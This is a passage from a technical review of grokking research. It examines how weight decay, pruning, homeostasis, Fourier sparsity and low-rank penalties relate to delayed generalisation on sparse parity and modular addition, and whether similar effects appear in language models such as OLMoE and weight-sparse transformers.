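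The learning-rate runs, in which the time to generalise changed about fourfold while the norm barely changed, do not distinguish between these possibilities. One would expect this result if weight decay has to bring the norm down to a particular level, because decay works in proportion to the learning rate. But the gradient's contribution to each step is also roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a network that slowly strengthens its relevant weights during the plateau could show the same fourfold change.

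Parity and modular addition may differ less than *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* suggests. The paper treats the two tasks as different and claims that, on modular addition, no strength of weight decay reaches the slow states with a high norm. However, the runs used for the comparison had weight decays from 1 to 8. Elsewhere, the paper reports that networks with a weaker decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the runs clamped at 1.15. Weaker decay can therefore reach at least some of those states on modular addition too.

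Other parity results also suggest that a low total norm is a poor explanation for generalisation. In Truong and colleagues' runs, the norm rose after the networks had fitted the training data, yet the networks remained accurate on new strings. The total norm includes both useful and spurious weights, so it can rise while the spurious ones shrink.

### Does removing connections help?

Leon tested more direct ways of reorganising a network on 40-bit parity with three relevant bits. He added different combinations of seven mechanisms inspired by biology to a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, with 20 runs for each combination. The training set size, loss, learning rate and weight decay matched those of Merrill and colleagues. Weight decay was on in every run, so the experiments test the mechanisms as additions to it, not as replacements.

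Two mechanisms had most of the effect:

- **Structural plasticity** removes connections. Every ten epochs, it keeps the largest 35% of the weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons, and the network ignores the others until the next update.
- **Homeostasis** regulates how often each neuron is active. It raises a neuron's threshold if the neuron responds to more than 12% of the strings in a batch, and lowers the threshold if it responds to fewer.

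With neither mechanism, nor any of the other five, the networks took 137 epochs on average to reach perfect test accuracy. Homeostasis alone reduced this to 69 epochs, structural plasticity alone to 43, and the two together to 22. Removing structural plasticity from the full set of seven also did more harm than removing homeostasis. On parity, then, removing connections had the largest single effect. (Leon ranks homeostasis first overall because it was the more consistent of the two across parity and a second task.)

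The mechanisms do different things, which is clearer when the time taken to fit the training strings is shown separately from the total time.

| Mechanisms switched on | Epochs to perfect training accuracy | Epochs to perfect test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 137 | 67 |
| Homeostasis and gain modulation | 20 | 66 | 46 |
| All except homeostasis | 26 | 35 | 9 |
| Homeostasis and structural plasticity | 19 | 22 | 3 |
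| All seven | 16 | 18 | 2 |

Gain modulation, which adjusts how strongly each neuron responds to a given string, had little effect of its own, so the second row mostly reflects homeostasis. Homeostasis made the networks fit their training strings much sooner but left most of the delay. The delay became short only when structural plasticity was on. Each figure averages only the runs that reached perfect accuracy, so a setting in which some runs failed could look faster than it was.

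These results fit the idea that spurious connections hinder generalisation. But structural plasticity cannot remove all of them. It keeps 14,000 of the network's 40,000 input connections. Only 3,000 of the 40,000 come from relevant bits, so at least 11,000 of the connections it keeps come from distractors. The gradient and weight decay still have to make those connections harmless.

The homeostasis result may depend on the target activity rate happening to match the task. In the eight-neuron parity network, each neuron responds to one of eight patterns, so it is active on 12.5% of strings, almost exactly Leon's target of 12%. With four relevant bits, the figure would be 6.25%. Repeating the experiment with four relevant bits and the same target would show whether homeostasis helps in general or mainly because its target suits three-bit parity.

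### Does the network have to use few neurons?

Leon sees his results as strong support for the view that networks grok sooner when they form a small subnetwork. His fastest networks had about seven active neurons by the pruning test, but networks with fewer active neurons were not always much faster. Networks with every mechanism except homeostasis had 8 active neurons on average and reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 35. When he also switched off gain modulation, the average rose to 24, yet the networks took only one epoch longer. A few unusual runs could have raised that average, so this comparison is only suggestive.

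To test whether sparsity alone helps, Minegishi and colleagues compared their grokking ticket with subnetworks of the same size, chosen before training either at random or by one of three established pruning methods. None of these learned modular addition as well as the ticket, and those chosen by the pruning methods also did worse than the full network. Sparsity therefore does not help if the wrong connections are kept.

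*Grokking Can Be Steered* provides the most direct test of whether a network needs few neurons. The paper uses a network trained on addition modulo 31, with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. The modified runs rescaled the gradients of these 256 neurons to equal length without changing their directions.

They measured how evenly the network used its neurons with the participation ratio:

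PR = (Σaⱼ)² / (n·Σaⱼ²)

where n is the number of neurons and aⱼ is the length of the list of weights leading out of neuron j. If two of four neurons have outgoing weights of length 1 and the other two have none, the ratio is 2²/(4 × 2) = 0.5, which corresponds to two neurons in use. If all four have the same length, it is 1.

Ordinary training gave a ratio of 0.60, or about 154 neurons. Equalising the gradients raised it to 0.99, or about 254 neurons, while test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both kinds of network computed the sum by the same method, based on periodic patterns. The contrast was larger in a layer of 2,048 neurons, where networks used 332 neurons after ordinary training and 2,046 after equalisation.

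Outgoing weights alone can be a misleading measure of participation, because rescaling a neuron can change them without changing the output. The experimenters also removed neurons one at a time and measured how much the output for the correct answer changed. By this measure, participation rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so the extra neurons contributed to the answer.

In the ordinary runs, the ratio fell from 0.997 when the network first fitted its training data to about 0.6 by the time it generalised. The modified runs are evidence against the explanation that the network generalised because it had concentrated its computation in fewer neurons. When the experimenters began to equalise the gradients of a network that had already generalised, the computation spread out again and test accuracy stayed above 95%.

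Weight decay helps explain why the computation becomes concentrated in a few neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* finds that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the pull of weight decay. Decay therefore removes neurons with weak gradients, even if a network that kept them would generalise almost as well. Reducing the decay on those neurons spread the computation out, as enlarging their gradients did. This supports the idea that Merrill and colleagues' parity networks ended with six to eight neurons because their neurons grew unequally, not because parity needs so few.

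*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same spreading on sparse parity. Its parity networks generalised without a delay, so they show that a parity solution can use many neurons, but not that a network can reach such a solution by grokking. The modular addition runs did grok, so they are better evidence on that point.

### Ignoring distractors without using few neurons

A parity network can use a thousand neurons equally and still be exactly right. One way to build it is to copy each neuron in the eight-neuron network 125 times and divide each copy's weights and biases by √125. The output and the L2 penalty, which is 16 after balancing, stay the same. The participation ratio is 1.

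The pruning test would still give this network a low effective sparsity. For any string, only the copies for one pattern are active, and one of them is enough to give the output the right sign. The test therefore needs only enough neurons to include at least one copy for each pattern, which takes about 22 on average if tiny random differences decide the order in which it adds them. So a low effective sparsity does not prove that the other neurons are idle. In Merrill and colleagues' networks, most of the others were idle because their weights had shrunk to almost nothing.

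A correct network's predictions cannot depend on the distractor bits, because flipping one never changes the label. If flipping a distractor bit changes the prediction for some string, the network is wrong on either the original string or the flipped one.

A network can generalise with nonzero weights on the distractors, as long as they don't change its predictions. For example, in the eight-neuron network with incoming weights and biases of size 1 and output weights of size ½, we can replace each neuron with two copies whose output weights have size ¼, and give one copy a weight of +0.5 on distractor x₄ and the other a weight of −0.5. Flipping x₄ swaps the two copies' roles, so their combined contribution stays the same. All sixteen neurons are therefore connected to x₄, but x₄ has no effect on the output. On any string, the two copies for the matching pattern together contribute 1 towards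 the correct label, and the copies for the three patterns that differ from it in one relevant bit subtract a total of 0.375. The output is 0.625 times the correct label, so every prediction is right.

The network connected to x₄ needs larger weights to produce an output of size 1, so its L2 penalty after balancing is about 26 instead of 16. L2 decay therefore favours removing connections to distractors even when they do no harm, but it does not favour using eight neurons over a thousand.

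## Do the findings hold on other tasks and in larger models?

In modular addition, the answer always depends on both numbers, so weight decay cannot help by cutting off irrelevant inputs. Pearce and colleagues still found a counterpart to the vanishing distractor weights. The weights of their generalising network became sparse, but only when expressed in different coordinates.

### Sparse after a Fourier transform

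Pearce and colleagues' network has a separate input for each number from 0 to 66, so each neuron has 67 incoming weights. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites these weights as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency 4, for instance, completes four cycles as the input number runs from 0 to 66. As the network generalised, most waves faded from each neuron's weights. In one run, only frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26 remained.

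Waves can solve the task because it wraps around, like hours on a clock. The neurons with frequency f together give each candidate answer c a score close to

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/67)

which is highest when c is the correct remainder. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 99.6% as much as the right one. If the four frequencies contribute equally, the best wrong answer scores only about 52% as much. Pearce and colleagues explain that several frequencies let the network lower its loss without larger weights, which decay would penalise.

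The L1 penalty on periodic weights depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a neuron's 67 weights trace a cosine wave of height 1. Their squares sum to 33.5 and their absolute values to about 43. After the Fourier transform, the only non-zero coefficient is about 5.8, so the squares still sum to 33.5 but the absolute values sum to only about 5.8. An L1 penalty on the Fourier coefficients, unlike one on the original weights, would therefore strongly favour periodic weights. An L2 penalty is the same in both coordinates, so it does not favour weights made up of few waves.

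### Why a product of two tables helped

Pearce and colleagues found that their network did not generalise when they trained its input and output tables directly, even with weight decay. They had to write at least one of the tables as a product of two smaller ones, for example

W_input = W_embed · W_in-proj

and apply the decay to the two factors. They also observed that multiplying the factors of a generalising network back together gave tables with large norms. They concluded that direct decay on those tables favours the wrong kind of solution.

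A theorem about factored tables suggests why. L2 decay applied directly to a table penalises the sum of its squared singular values, which are the strengths of the patterns in its singular value decomposition. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) proved in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that L2 decay on two factors acts like a penalty on the plain sum of the singular values of their product. This sum is the nuclear norm, and penalising it favours tables of low rank.

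Periodic weights have low rank. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so four frequencies fit in a table of rank 8, whereas a table for 24 neurons can have a rank of up to 24. The following comparison uses invented singular values to show how the two penalties can give conflicting results.

| Table | Singular values | Sum of squares (direct decay) | Sum (decay on factors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, rank 8 | Eight of 1.5 | 18 | 12 |
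| Unstructured, rank 24 | Twenty-four of 0.6 | 8.6 | 14.4 |

Direct decay favours the unstructured table, and decay on the factors favours the periodic one, although the periodic table has the larger norm.

Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the exact effect of weight decay in a simple linear network. Decay of strength λ on the factors lowers every singular value by λ, or to zero if the value is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.4, the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Decay on a single weight matrix instead divides every value by 1.4, so all five remain above zero. L1 and L2 penalties on individual weights differ in the same way.

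This explanation fits what Pearce and colleagues observed, but they did not test it, and low rank does not account for all the results. Factoring the input table instead of the output table helped in some of their setups and hurt in others. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) reports that the rank of such a product fell under three different training setups, but that changes in rank alone did not capture when grokking began.

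Not every network needs factoring, either. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with unfactored tables on modular addition, and the networks generalised even without explicit regularisation. The neurons in these networks square the weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. Pearce and colleagues show that squaring makes an exact periodic solution possible, while their ReLU construction is approximate.

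### A penalty has to suit the solution

More generally, a penalty helps when the quantity it penalises is smaller for the generalising solution than for the memorising one. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* tests this idea on a problem called sparse recovery. A linear model has to find 100 hidden numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, with known weights. With a weak L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and found the hidden numbers much later. With L2 alone, the error changed abruptly late in training as the weights shrank, but the model never found the hidden numbers.

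For example, suppose the hidden list is (0, 1) and the only measurement is a₁ + 2a₂ = 2. Minimizing the sum of absolute values (L1) recovers the hidden list, with a sum of 1. Minimizing the sum of squares (L2) instead gives (0.4, 0.8), with a sum of 0.8, which fits the measurement equally well but is wrong.

The same paper describes a second mismatch. In completing a low-rank table from some of its entries, a nuclear-norm penalty produced grokking, but an L1 penalty did so only when the table was also extremely sparse.

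On modular addition, L1, L2 and the nuclear norm all produced grokking. The network learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the addition table, and its embedding multiplied another weight matrix, as in the factored networks of Pearce and colleagues. L1 can work here even though it penalises a wave heavily in the original coordinates, because the memorising weights are dense too. Under all three penalties, the delay was longer when the product of learning rate and penalty strength was smaller. Parity is a more favourable case because all three penalties suit its solution in the original weights.

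### How necessary is decay on modular addition?

The evidence on whether grokking requires weight decay differs between networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that small transformers did not grok modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularisation, and that they took much longer when the decay was weaker. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms. But the networks of Doshi and colleagues and the two-layer network of Kumar and colleagues generalised without weight decay.

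He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the loss and weight decay separate roles. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the others. In their account of grokking, the network memorises during this competition, and weight decay later removes leftover noise from the features. This resembles the parity account, in which the gradient strengthens the useful weights and decay removes the rest.

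The resulting network was not sparse in neurons, though. When He and colleagues trained 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, each neuron settled on a single frequency, but all 512 stayed in use with weights of nearly equal size, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. Adding the neurons' outputs cancelled the noise in individual neurons. The run used the whole addition table, so it shows what a solution looks like but not how a network reaches one after memorising. The finding that six or eight neurons take over on parity may therefore be specific to that setting, as the runs with equalised gradients also suggested.

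### Memorising and generalising side by side

In 2023, Doshi and colleagues showed that a network can memorise and generalise at the same time. They trained networks on modular arithmetic with some of the training labels replaced at random. In their main example, they trained the network on half of all possible input pairs, with 35% of the labels in that half corrupted. Without regularisation, the network memorised the corrupted labels and still reached nearly 100% test accuracy.

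They then looked for the neurons responsible for each. If c₁, c₂, … are the Fourier coefficients of a neuron's weights, the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σ|cⱼ|⁴ / (Σ|cⱼ|²)²

The ratio equals 1 when a single coefficient holds all the weight and about 0.01 when 97 coefficients share it equally. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

Pruning confirmed that some neurons generalise while others memorise. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons with the lowest ratios, the network stopped reproducing the corrupted labels, and its accuracy on the uncorrupted data became perfect. When they removed the neurons with the highest ratios, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the corrupted labels. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between periodic weights and accuracy, because they intervened on the neurons. They could do so only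 because they knew in advance what generalising weights look like, which is also the advantage of studying parity.

Weight decay caused the network to unlearn the corrupted labels during training. Training accuracy settled near 65% while test accuracy was 100%, so the network gave the correct sum even for training examples with wrong labels. Weight decay did this by turning memorising neurons into periodic ones, whereas in the parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, most memorising neurons shrank to almost nothing. Batch normalisation left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output. Very strong weight decay eventually drove the weights towards zero, which destroyed networks that had already generalised.

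The order of events also differed from the parity run of Pearce and colleagues, where test accuracy jumped as the last spurious weights disappeared. With corrupted labels, test accuracy rose first and the network discarded its memorised answers later. One possible reason is that leftover memorising weights do less damage on modular addition. The weights for the number 12, for example, affect only sums that contain 12, whereas a distractor weight on parity can disturb the output on every string.

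### Addition, division and swapped pairs

A network may do more than memorise before it groks. Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and on division, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and three random seeds for each task. On addition, test accuracy was above chance before grokking, which could be because the network recalled the answer to b + a when tested on a + b. Test accuracy on division stayed near zero until the network grokked.

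If half of all pairs are in the training set, a model can solve about half of the remaining sums by reusing the answer for the same two numbers in the opposite order. This fails on division because reversing the order, as in 12/30 and 30/12, usually changes the answer.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that the network before grokking was not strictly memorising. Their evidence is that two percentages match. This is suggestive, but it does not show that the sums the network got right were the swapped ones. The plots for these runs show only accuracy, so they do not show whether a small group of neurons came to determine the network's output, as on parity.

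If they are right, the clean split between memorising and generalising on parity partly comes from the choice of task.

### Grokking in language models

Researchers have also produced grokking on more natural data, though often with unusual settings. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) cites earlier experiments that induced it on images of handwritten digits and film reviews by using large initial weights and a small weight decay.

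Merrill and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, but they speculated that growing norms and sparsity might help abilities emerge in large models, as they seem to on parity. They pointed to earlier findings that the weights of T5, a Google language model, grew steadily in training, and that a small set of large weights dominates the predictions of some trained models.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Language models usually see each text about once, instead of fitting a fixed training set and then revisiting it for thousands of epochs. The researchers therefore counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. They measured generalisation with benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and scientific knowledge, after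 briefly tuning each saved version of the model to follow instructions.

They grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them and the benchmark questions by when it began to answer them consistently, then paired each group of texts with a group of questions on similar content. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking because different groups go through it at different times.

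OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its components, called experts. After the loss levelled off, the model increasingly sent similar texts along similar routes through the experts. The similarity of the routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at more than 0.92 in all four subjects, more strongly and consistently than the training loss did.

This is weak evidence that language models grok in the sense used on parity:

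- The study covers one model at ten points in training, and the correlations use only the points after accuracy began to rise. Two quantities that both change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.
- Grouping questions by when the model starts to answer them consistently guarantees that accuracy within each group rises steeply at that time. The sharpness of the rise is therefore partly a product of the method.
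- Low loss on a text need not mean that the model has memorised it. Li and colleagues note that the loss can level off before the model has even seen the text.
- They did not vary weight decay, so the results cannot show whether it contributes.

*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* is also a case study of one model, Llama-3.2-1B. It reports support for the hypothesis that grokking occurs when a model's internal circuits become more stable across related subtasks. It does not address the removal of irrelevant connections by weight decay either.

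### What weight decay does in language models

There is better evidence that weight decay simplifies the weights of language models, but the simplification is not always useful. A transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, multiply pairs of weight matrices together. Decay on both matrices should therefore simplify their product by lowering its rank. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed this in language models, even when every training batch was new. They also found signs of it in the published weights of Llama 2.

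Lower rank hurt performance on some tasks, and the models did better when the attention layers had their own weight decay setting. Unlike a parity network, a language model may need many weak patterns.

Many newer transformers normalize some signals, so doubling certain weight matrices has no effect on the output. Ordinary weight decay can then shrink those matrices without simplifying what they compute. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) proposes a decay that acts like a nuclear-norm penalty, which favors low-rank matrices. In preliminary experiments, it improved grokking on modular addition with little training data.

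### Sparsity by force

Researchers can also make a language model sparse without waiting for weight decay. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models.

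They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of internal components and connections, that could still perform it. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One circuit for closing quotations had only 12 components and 9 connections. Removing a circuit's components severely damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on them.

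With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

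The loss of capability suggests that many of the connections in a language model are useful, unlike the distractor connections in the parity task. Gao and colleagues did not study delayed generalisation, and they chose the amount of sparsity in advance, so their results are not evidence that ordinary training would have produced a sparse model.

It is also uncertain how faithfully the small circuits represent the full model. To find them, Gao and colleagues fixed the deleted components at their average activity, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up on such models, cites a critique from the same year, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.
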